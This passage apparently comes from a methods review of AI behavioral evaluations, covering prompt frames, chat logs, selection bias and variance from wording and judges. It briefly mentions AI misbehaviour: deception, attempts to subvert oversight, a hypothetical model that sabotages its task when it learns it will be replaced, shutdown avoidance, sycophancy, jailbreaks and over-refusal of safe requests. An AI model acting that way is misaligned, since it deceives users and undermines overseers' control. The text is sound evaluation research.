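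Every risk has the same weight, as in XSTest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 overall, where 1 means refusing everything, but 0.42 on regulated advice. If regulated advice made up 40% of the target population and the model scored 0.89 on the rest, its overall score would be 0.70.

A list of risks also doesn't determine which prompts represent each risk. On the English prompts of the 2024 edition, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.61. On the new English prompts, with the same judge, Kimi K2 scored 0.62 and Llama scored 0.64. The 21 added risks make up only 6% of the list, too few to explain this reversal, so most of it must come from the rewritten prompts.

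### Prompts written by models

Language models wrote most of the 154 test sets in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. To test for a trait, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree with and others that they would reject. A second model filtered out poor examples, and the tested model then said whether it agreed with each remaining statement. To test for sycophancy, a model wrote short biographies of people with particular political views, each followed by a political question from that person.

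Human raters found the items relevant and mostly agreed with the labels. These ratings show that the prompts were on topic, but not that they resemble what users write. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has a model conduct whole conversations instead. The company has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it has since handed development over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the procedure with a test in which a user is entering a manic episode:

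1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario. This one tells an "auditor" model to play the user and see whether the tested model will support irrational plans.
2. The auditor writes a system prompt and an opening message. The user might say that they have been awake for two days and want to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night.
3. The tested model replies, and the auditor decides what to send next. If the scenario involves tools, the auditor invents their results.
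4. If the model objects, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a softer version, such as a request for help with a spontaneous road trip. The tested model has no record of the discarded branch.
5. A judge model reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy.

Rollback makes Petri efficient at finding failures, but the failure rate then depends on how the evaluator counts branches. Suppose an audit has three branches and the model misbehaves only in the first. The audit is a failure if one bad branch is enough, a success if only the last branch counts, and a third of a failure if the evaluator averages the branches. Users can retry too, but few search for the wording that will make a model agree.

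The seed instructions are the first part of Petri's frame. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises researchers to brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues, then draft seeds, try them on a few models, and drop those that are unlikely to be informative. It suggests including older models that misbehave more readily, to see whether a seed can elicit any misbehavior. This favors failure-selected prompts, which are kept because some model misbehaved on them.

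Anthropic acknowledges that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the share of seeds that could elicit a given behavior is "largely arbitrary." Version 2.0 added 70 seeds to the original 111. If 20 of the original seeds lead a model to flatter the user and none of the new ones could, its flattery rate falls from 18% to 11% even though the model hasn't changed.

Other researchers also change the seed list. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed 32 of the 181 seeds, drew 50 of the remaining 149 at random, and turned rollback off. Its coding-agent tests used only the 12 best-fitting seeds and 12 rephrasings. Those tests used Dish, an add-on that runs the tested model with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. Dish makes the setting more realistic, but the tasks still come from the seeds and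 the auditor.

With Bloom, a related tool, a model writes even the seeds. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user describes a behavior, such as validating someone's fantastical beliefs, and a model produces scenarios and a scoring guide from that description. Different settings produce different test suites, so two teams that both report a Bloom score for sycophancy may have run quite different tests. Meridian Labs therefore asks researchers to publish the full configuration with their results.

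### A generator's habits

What the generating model tends to write makes up the rest of the frame. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found a lighthouse in half of the 20,000 stories that models wrote for its experiment. The prompt shown with this example was just "write a story." *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes such repetition to the lack of memory between batches, which lets a model return to its most probable outputs each time. Writing from a crowd of people varies naturally because the people are different, and random personas, as in AIR-BENCH Live, are an attempt to imitate that variation.

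Models also write differently from users. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model reconstructed real user messages from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. A judge scored each message separately for how much it resembled a user's writing. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The largest difference was in how the writer spread information over the conversation.

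*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared human customers with models playing customers. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of the humans' turns, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of the humans' turns. Real customers also used more accusatory language. The study concludes that simulated users put the tested agent in "easy mode" because it has less ambiguity and anger to deal with. It is less clear how this would skew a behavioral test. A model that gives in to angry users would look better with a polite simulator, but one that goes along with friendly users might look worse.

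Giving the model that writes the prompts better material doesn't reliably help it elicit the target behavior. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave a Petri auditor either a codebase or transcripts of the tested model's earlier behavior. The codebase sometimes reduced how much of the target behavior the auditor elicited, and the transcripts had no convincing benefit. So a Petri score depends on the auditor and the material it is given, as well as on the tested model.

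### How far these prompts are from ordinary use

AdvBench and HarmBench, the sets of harmful requests that Kaur compared with 9,089 real queries, are common tests of whether models refuse. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports that an uncensored chatbot wrote AdvBench's 520 prompts. The researchers pooled these with HarmBench and a third set, StrongREJECT, then removed near-duplicates and a few items outside their scope, which left only 360 AdvBench prompts. They checked the three sets against a separate list of hazards and found that none covered privacy or self-harm, so they wrote 30 prompts on these subjects.

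Kaur's July 2026 comparison used real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from a website where people try out different models. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Similarity based on word overlap was 0.18 among test prompts and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. On a neural measure that also picks up similar meanings in different words, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

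A test of harmful requests should have a narrow theme, so some similarity among its prompts is expected. A few hundred recipe requests from the same log would probably also resemble one another more than they resemble everything else in it. A bigger concern is that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the log on two measures of distance between whole collections. If both sets represented the same population of harmful requests, they should be closer. Kaur concludes that the two sets sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks.

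The log contains mostly ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how closely these prompts resemble real attacks. A model's refusal rate on AdvBench is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to typical users, though it could still be a fair one for crude attacks.

A deliberately narrow theme doesn't explain every mismatch with real use. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real questions that people ask language models. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations. However, the topics in the latest major report from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, closely matched those users ask about. An expert list can evidently be a good source of topics for prompts, although checking this one required real conversations.

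### Templates taken from real requests

Constructed prompts can start from real user messages. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measures which political slants models show when they help people write. The researchers collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real conversations and kept English ones that might be relevant. A classifier found 32,100 about political issues. Software grouped similar messages, and the researchers turned the groups into 212 issues, such as AI regulation.

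The templates come from 8,700 of these messages that asked for help with writing. Four annotators replaced the issue in each message with a placeholder, removed any slant, and left everything else unchanged, including mistakes. One template reads "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Combining 3,916 distinct templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gives 2,490,576 prompts.

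The wording therefore comes from real users and is more varied than most authors could invent. Every issue also appears in the same templates, so differences between issues can't come from differences in phrasing. For 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses.

The combinations of template and issue, however, are not taken from real use. Pairing every template with every issue assumes that how people ask has nothing to do with what they ask about. Suppose a model's writing is slanted in 60% of raps and 10% of essays, whatever the issue. If half of the templates ask for raps and half for essays, the test finds slant in 35% of responses on every issue. But if nine in ten requests about politicians are for raps and nine in ten about taxes are for essays, users see slant in 55% of responses about politicians and 15% of those about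 taxes. The equal 35% rates correctly show that the issue itself has no effect, but they don't match how often either group of users sees slanted text.

The weights are also artificial, because each issue and each template counts once, however many people used it, even though groups of similar messages ranged from 15 to 540 messages. The method leaves out later turns, 39 groups of very toxic messages, and issues too rare to form a group. About 39% of the political messages belonged to no group. Since the annotators removed the users' own slant, the neutral prompts don't test how a model responds to someone who has already taken a side, although the positive and negative versions partly make up for this. Röttger and colleagues say that they did not aim to represent any particular political or cultural context fully. The issues and templates come from five logs, so they can only be as representative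 as those logs.

IssueBench covers users' wording better than prompt sets that authors or models invent, but its overall averages don't show how often real users would encounter a behavior. An evaluator could calculate that rate, at least for the users in the logs, by recording how often each issue and template occurred together.

### Where constructed prompts are the right tool

Constructed prompts work well for showing that a behavior occurs at all. When Anthropic introduced Petri, it ran the 111 seeds on 14 models and found deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Searching a log for an example of each could take far longer, and the log might not contain one.

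Constructed prompts are also better than logs for finding what causes a behavior, because an evaluator can change one feature and keep everything else the same. Logs rarely contain two conversations that differ in only one feature. Röttger and colleagues ran the same 250 safe prompts on Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, and found that removing the system prompt reduced full refusals from 38% to 14%.

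We can judge how well such an effect generalizes partly from how much it varies within the test. Removing the system prompt reduced full refusals for all ten types of prompt, by 8 to 36 percentage points. It's therefore reasonable to guess that in actual use, removing it would also reduce refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous. But the average fall of 24 points depends on the mix of types, so there's no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

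Written prompts can also cover situations that have not yet occurred in use, or have occurred too rarely to appear in a log. Anthropic says its brainstorming for Petri includes behaviors that may only matter for more capable future models. Petri's newer seeds cover collusion between several AI agents, and cases in which a model can call on another model that has no safety constraints. A developer who relied on production traffic for such cases would learn how the model handles them only after release.

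Such a test estimates how often the model misbehaves if the situation arises. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 30% of tests in which it learns that it is about to be replaced, and that it would do so equally often in use. This kind of sabotage would then occur in three sessions per million if the model learns this in one deployed session in 100,000, and in 3,000 per million if it does so in one in 100. The test result is 30% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires information about deployment.

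## What do crowd-sourced prompts and public chat logs cover?

Evaluators can also use prompts that other people wrote for their own reasons. These include requests that no evaluator would have invented, but who writes them depends on what the collector offers, such as pay, a way to compare models, or free use of ChatGPT.

### Crowdworkers and red-teamers

Crowdworkers write prompts because a company pays them to, and red-teamers write prompts to make the model misbehave. Neither group usually needs the answer. One large early set of such prompts is Anthropic's HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) dataset. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) lists it as 338,704 conversations by only 143 people, an average of almost 2,400 each. The average prompt had 18.9 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), or about 14 English words.

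The 338,704 conversations come from only 143 people, so they give less precise results than their number suggests. If a model's results on prompts from the same person are slightly correlated (0.05), the usual survey formula for clustered samples implies that the dataset gives about as much precision as 2,800 independent conversations. Collecting more conversations from the same people would add very little precision.

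About 13,500 people contributed to Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset. OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for sexual, violent and hateful content among other things, flagged only 0.53% of their messages. People who write for a public dataset have little reason to request explicit stories or describe their own troubles. In a red-team dataset, the writers' assignment determines how common harmful requests are. A model's overall misbehavior rate on either dataset therefore depends heavily on the writers' instructions.

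### Visitors to a comparison site

The million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from April to August 2023. They come from a website where anyone could use 25 models for free, without registering. To keep people interested, Zheng and colleagues regularly published leaderboards and created Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models side by side. Visitors consented to the release of their conversations by accepting the site's terms of use.

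*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes these visitors as people who came to evaluate models. Their conversations are shorter than those in WildChat, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. That description doesn't fit the whole log, because the site also had an ordinary chat page with a single model. Almost half of all conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model.

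Someone trying out a chatbot has little reason to paste in a contract or ask for help with a divorce. Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from a sample of 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by topic. Coding and software was the most common subject, and two groups contained many copies of the same template, probably sent by scripts. The researchers warn that the mix of topics may not match real use.

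What visitors asked also varied with the model. The moderation filter flagged a user's message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Repeated prompts may account for part of this difference. The filter flagged Vicuna-33B's replies in nearly as many conversations, so people who wanted explicit material may also have settled on a model that supplied it. A log collected with one model may therefore have a different mix of prompts than another model would receive.

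### Free ChatGPT in exchange for consent

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) collected conversations from two free chatbots that people could use for their own purposes. Both were on the Hugging Face website, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, this produced 1,039,785 public conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

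*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the offer may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that users had an incentive to submit sensitive or disallowed tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raise the opposite concern, that people would keep sensitive matters out of conversations they had agreed to share.

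Both concerns may be right, because they involve different kinds of sensitive content. Anonymity makes it easier to request pornography, and 88.5% of the user messages that the moderation filter flagged in WildChat were sexual. Users who know their chats will be published have a good reason not to paste in a client's files. WildChat therefore probably has too many sexual requests and too few confidential ones.

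Most WildChat conversations are short. In OpenAI's sample of roughly 100,000, about 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Zhao and colleagues found that 3.7% of conversations had more than ten turns. They also classified 1,000 conversations by task. Among the English ones, 62% were requests for help with writing, including fiction, and 6.7% were about coding. Coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February 2026, so an evaluator who treated WildChat as a sample of Claude's traffic would give coding about a fifth of the weight it should have.

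Some of the prompts in public chat logs are automated. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found large groups of near-identical automated prompts, including requests from image-generation and data-labeling bots. They kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters, so bots make up a smaller share of their set than of the original log.

People also repeat themselves. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed 211,414 WildChat conversations that open with a request. They found that 28% came from 2,032 regular users, who quickly settled into a few habitual phrasings. Zhao and colleagues also found many exact copies of jailbreaks that circulate online. One, called "Narotica", appears 3,903 times from only 211 users.

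| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Average user message, in tokens | Flagged user messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 33 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who later shared a conversation | 94 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model comparison site | 70 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | People who consented in exchange for free access | 296 | 6.05% |

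The same moderation filter produced all four percentages, so the large differences between them mostly reflect who took part and why. ShareGPT has a further problem, because its users decided whether to share a conversation after reading the replies. Funny or impressive replies were therefore more likely to end up in the dataset than dull or embarrassing ones. WildChat's users consented before seeing any replies, so their consent couldn't depend on how the model behaved in that conversation.

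### Why a larger log doesn't correct the mix

A million conversations may seem too many to be badly unrepresentative. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a unit's value and whether it is in the sample. For a behavior rate, ρ is positive if conversations in which the model misbehaves are more likely than others to be in the log. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of N units, but ρ can be larger when people select themselves.

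Meng applied the formula to polling for the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. That figure is the effective sample size, which accounts for bias as well as chance.

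The same calculation applies to a chat log. Suppose the target population is a billion conversations, the log contains a million of them, and the model misbehaves in 2% of the billion. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √999 × 0.14, or 2.2 percentage points, so the log gives a rate of 4.2%. This happens if conversations with misbehavior are about twice as likely as others to be in the log. The usual margin of error would be only 0.04 points, and with ten million conversations from the same kinds of users it would shrink to about 0.01 points, but the estimate would still be 4.2%.

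*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) measures such errors against the US government's count of vaccinations. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 dose by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size in April was less than 10. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by Axios and Ipsos was off by 4.2 points, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

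The small panel did better mainly because Ipsos recruited from a list of postal addresses and supplied internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and did not weight its results by education, so people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. They were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

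The large US surveys also ranked the states poorly at first. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the official one, so it put about a third of all pairs of states in the wrong order. By May the correlation was 0.78, and about one pair in nine was wrong. Two models run on the same log at least receive the same prompts, but their order can still be wrong if the log has too many prompts that one of them handles poorly.

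Bradley and colleagues needed the official count to discover any of this. Meng explains that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about the people missing from it. For chat logs, the equivalent of the official count is a company's production traffic, which outsiders rarely see. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could compare WildChat with production traffic, and they found WildChat a loose but useful guide to ordinary chat and a much weaker one to agentic behavior.

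### What filtering does to a log

Researchers seldom use a whole log, and the part they keep may no longer represent the range of use that made the log attractive. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, which it describes as covering the full range of how people use AI. It then dropped conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, along with those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of failures that users don't notice, but they remove cases where ChatGPT wrongly refused a harmless request at the outset.

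According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), WildChat's newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes later models such as GPT-4o and o1. The public version omits conversations flagged as toxic, which leaves about 3.2 million. It therefore lacks many of the prompts an evaluator would need to measure how often a model helps with harmful requests.

Filtering by topic is less of a problem when the claim is about that topic. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the 3.2 million conversations to 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy. They then read these until they had 30 requests for advice in each of nine categories, 270 in total. GPT-5.5 gave good enough responses to 98% of them and Llama 4 to 47%.

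Neither model's behavior affected which prompts Kim and colleagues chose, so these percentages can be informative about requests for security advice. But each category counts equally, however common it is. The researchers also excluded toxic conversations and some jailbreaks, so the set probably contains too few requests for help with attacks.

Other filters select prompts by how a model responded. For *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for real messages to which chatbots respond with flattery, claims to have feelings, or other behavior that encourages an unhealthy attachment. They wrote ten rules against such behavior and searched the opening messages of WildChat conversations (3.2 million in all, 1.4 million in English). A small model picked out casual conversations in which ChatGPT's reply broke a rule, and two stronger models checked its choices, which left 1,047 candidates.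 Removing duplicates and close variants reduced these to 368, and a manual check reduced them to 322.

The 322 messages are about one in 4,300 of the English messages, and each was included because ChatGPT's response to it broke a rule. Huang and colleagues added 647 rewritten messages, which they also kept only if a model's response broke a rule. They then ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on every message and recorded, for each message, the rules that at least one of the three broke. Each message-rule pair became a check, for a total of 3,147.

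Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, because most users send messages that give a chatbot no occasion to break these rules. Adjusting for the discarded messages wouldn't produce that rate either, because nobody knows how often the newer models would fail on messages that ChatGPT handled well.

One of the ten rules forbids a chatbot from suggesting that the conversation move to another channel unless the user asks. Huang and colleagues dropped this rule from the test because filtering left no violations of it. A new model could therefore break the rule constantly without affecting its score.

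### Prompts chosen because a model failed

With the LMSYS log, we can compare a set of conversations selected for model failures with the traffic it came from. Zheng and colleagues took the top five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models and ran several models on the resulting 50 conversations. The table compares those results with how often the same models gave flagged replies in their conversations on the website.

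| Model | Conversations on the site with a flagged reply | Flagged replies on the 50 selected prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.18% | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 0.80% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5% | 34% |
| Alpaca 13B | 3.4% | 74% |

Selection raised four of the rates by a factor of 22 to 27, but Llama 2's by a factor of 90, so knowing GPT-4's factor wouldn't let you work out Llama 2's rate on the site. The models are in the same order in both columns, apart from a tie. This is some support for using such sets to compare models, although 50 prompts is a small sample and each model had received different conversations on the site.

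Failure-selected prompts also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 100 of 10,000 prompts and has a 4% chance of misbehaving on each of the other 9,900. An evaluator who runs every prompt once will see about 496 failures, 100 from the first group and 396 from the second. If the evaluator runs the same model again on only those 496 prompts, it will fail on the same 100 and about 16 of the rest, or 23% of the set. The failure rate falls from 100% to 23% through regression to the mean, because many of the original failures were due to chance.

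In the notation of the first section, where h(x) is the chance of misbehavior on prompt x and P(x) is that prompt's share of the population, the expected rate on the second run is:

rate on rerun = Σ P(x) h(x)² / Σ P(x) h(x)

This rate is never lower than the true rate, which is about 5% in the example, and the two are equal only if every prompt has the same chance of failure. A developer who tests a new model on the old model's failures should therefore rerun the old model on them and use that result as the baseline. In the example, a new model that fails on 23% of the set is no better than the old one.

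A rerun doesn't make the set fair for comparing models, though. A second model could misbehave equally often overall, but the 100 prompts it always fails on could be unrelated to the first model's. It would fail on about 5% of the set, compared with 23% for the model whose failures determined which prompts stayed. Someone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the second model was much safer.

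Benchmark builders often drop questions that most of a panel of models answer correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved. Li shows that a panel member's own vote on which tasks to keep can't raise its score on the remaining tasks, provided that the same responses are used for voting and scoring. The vote matters only when the other members are so evenly divided that it decides the outcome, and then the task stays if the member failed it and is dropped if the member solved it.

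The size of the penalty depends on the panel. In Li's simulations with random panels of eight, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on programming tasks from BigCodeBench and by 6.48 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 96 models on the panel, the BigCodeBench penalty fell to 0.39 points. A model that selects prompts alone, as ChatGPT did in the first stage of *Eudaimonia*, scores zero on its own first run.

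Some of the penalty is bad luck that a rerun would remove. Li also scored panel members on the same BigCodeBench tasks in a second prompt format, using responses that hadn't counted as votes. The penalty for a panel of eight was then 1.24 points, a little under a third of the penalty on the responses used as votes. Because the prompt format also changed, this wasn't an independent rerun, but the remaining penalty suggests that selection also picks out lasting weaknesses.

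Related models tend to share those weaknesses. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, members of that family that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more mixed panel. Li measured this on tests of ability, but the argument about votes applies equally to misbehavior. If a company builds a test from its own chatbot's failures, the test is likely to be somewhat harder for that company's other models than for a competitor's. Li recommends that benchmark builders name the models on the panel, and that anyone comparing models report results for panel members and their relatives separately.

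## How much of a result depends on wording and on which prompts were drawn?

Two teams that test the same model with prompts from the same frame will usually report different behavior rates. They will have drawn different prompts, and they may phrase the same question differently. The model may also respond differently to the same prompt, and the teams' judges may disagree about what counts as, for example, flattery. Each of these differences can change the published rate, but the margin of error usually reflects only one or two of them.

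### Four sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for sycophancy with 100 situations, called items. In one item, a user has quit a job without notice. The user can ask "Was I wrong to quit like that?" or "Do you think it was wrong of me to quit like that?", which are two wordings of the same item. The model's answer varies between runs because the software picks each word partly at random, and two judges may score the same answer differently.

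A variance decomposition estimates how much each source of variance contributes. The evaluator runs every item in several wordings, several times, with several judges, and compares the averages. Items contribute a lot of variance if some have much higher rates than others, while wording contributes little if every wording has about the same average rate. Sources can also interact. For example, two judges may find the same overall rate but disagree about individual responses because one is strict about praise and the other about missing criticism.

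In symbols, the score on item i in wording w from judge j is:

Y = μ + aᵢ + b_w + c_j + e

Here μ is the average rate, and a, b and c are the amounts by which the item, the wording and the judge raise or lower it. The remainder, e, contains the run-to-run randomness and, for simplicity, the interactions. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of a single score. For an average over N items, each in V wordings with J judges and R runs, the variance is roughly:

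Var(average) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(remainder)/(N × V × J × R)

More items reduce the item and remainder terms but not the wording and judge terms. Suppose the rate is 20%, so a single yes/no score has a variance of 0.16, of which items contribute 0.09, wording 0.0016, judges 0.0025, and the remainder 0.0659. With one wording, one judge and one run, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points for 100 items and 6.4 for 10,000. The usual formula, which treats all variation as averaging out over items, gives 4 points and 0.4 points. If five judges each score the original 100 items in five wordings, the true standard error falls to 4.2 points, with a quarter as many scores as the 10,000-item test.

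In Messing's safety data, 95% intervals contained the right value only 80% of the time when they did not account for variation in wording and judges, and 93% of the time when they did.

Evaluators can also miss run-to-run variation by accident. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had model judges score the same responses three times. The scores at first appeared never to change, because the service that passed on the requests had stored the first answers and returned identical copies in 99.8% of cases.

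### Rewording the test prompt

The early evidence that wording matters comes from tests of ability. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as punctuation, and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) rephrased the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the ranking of 20 models depended on the phrasing.

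A more recent variance decomposition found that wording had almost no effect. Messing gave three models 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with reworded instructions. Wording accounted for about 0.5% of the variance, compared with 43% for differences between questions, 21% for differences in which questions each model got right, and 20% for run-to-run randomness.

These results are compatible because Sclar and colleagues reported the largest gap they found between formats, while Messing measured the typical effect of paraphrases written by Claude Opus 4.6. Messing treats his estimate as a lower bound, since one model's paraphrases are probably more alike than paraphrases by different people. So the measured effect of wording depends on how varied the wordings are.

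Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation of why wording matters. In the language models they examined, the internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer, whereas an image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same kind closer together. Forcing the two representations to coincide at one layer made the outputs less sensitive to wording, which suggests that the distance is part of the cause. The template around a question usually affected the models' raw outputs more than the question did. But all of these models were small, and some were versions of GPT-2, so the template may matter less in current models.

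There is less evidence about tests of behavior. In a five-day project in 2026, a group new to the field had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variations of prompts from three alignment tests, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy. The group ran them on 14 models. Most effects were inconsistent across models and tests. Deeper changes, such as a different tone, did not reliably affect results more than typos did, and more capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the variations.

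The one exception was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which consistently raised sycophancy scores, especially in less capable models. On the sycophancy test, nearly all models also varied more between rewordings than between repeats of the same prompt.

The project used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. That is enough to show that rewording can change how sycophantic a model appears, but not to estimate the size of the effect in general. Suppose the effect of a hypothetical framing varies across original prompts with a standard deviation of s, and the evaluator measures it perfectly on each. The 95% margin of error on the average effect is then about 2.5s with three original prompts and 9s with two, compared with 0.4s with 30. Running each prompt more times doesn't narrow this margin, and neither does adding models, because all 14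 received the same few prompts.

It's also debatable whether a hypothetical framing is a rewording. Someone who asks what the model would think if they quit their job may want a different answer from someone who has already quit.

For a rate claim, wording is part of the target population as well as a source of noise. In the notation of the first section, two wordings of a question are two prompts x, each with its own share P(x) of real use. Suppose a model flatters 5% of users who write "Be honest, was I wrong?" and 25% of those who write "I was right, wasn't I?" If 90% of users write the second version and the rest write the first, the overall rate is 23%. Weighting the two wordings equally gives 15%, and repeating the test doesn't correct this error.

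### Rewording the judge's instructions

Messing also broke down the variance in the scores of the 141 responses to AILuminate safety prompts described in the first section. Three judge models each scored every response eight times for each combination of five wordings of the question and three settings of randomness. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance in single scores, and wording for about 4%.

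The wording here is the wording of the judge's instructions. Each item in this analysis is a test prompt together with a model's response, and the five wordings are different ways of asking a judge whether that response is safe. The tested models never saw these wordings, so we can't infer from the 4% whether a model would have behaved differently if the user had phrased a request differently, and the 4% doesn't conflict with the sycophancy result above.

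The judges agreed about most responses and called 94% of them safe. They disagreed about a few borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. Even so, Messing calculates that relying on one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the overall result. When he switched to more capable judges, three leading models, their disagreement about particular responses rose to 61% of the variance.

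Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and varied its instructions much more. Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the responses under 12 versions of the instructions, which all defined harm the same way. The versions differed in whether they asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they described the judge as a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three phrasings.

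| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Phrasing alone caused most of this variation. DeepSeek V3's rate differed by up to 20.1 points between versions with the same structure and the same description of the judge. The version also determined whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer or less safe than GLM-5. Zhang had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so we don't know which version is closest to the truth.

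A factor that explains little of the variance in single scores can still change the overall rate a lot, so DeepSeek V3's range of 24 points is compatible with Messing's 4%. DeepSeek V3's 12 rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points, or a variance of about 0.008. A single verdict at its average rate of 26% has a variance of 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.19. The instructions therefore account for about 4% of the variance here too. Averaging over 400 responses removes most of the other 96% but not the effect of the instructions. Messing's overall result was much steadier than Zhang's, with a 95% interval of 2.8 points either way.

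Sensitivity to the judge's instructions also depends on which prompts are in the set. Between versions of the instructions, the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points on copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, by 3.5 points on cybercrime, and not at all on harassment. Reasonable judges can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful. Without copyright requests, the results would have looked much more robust.

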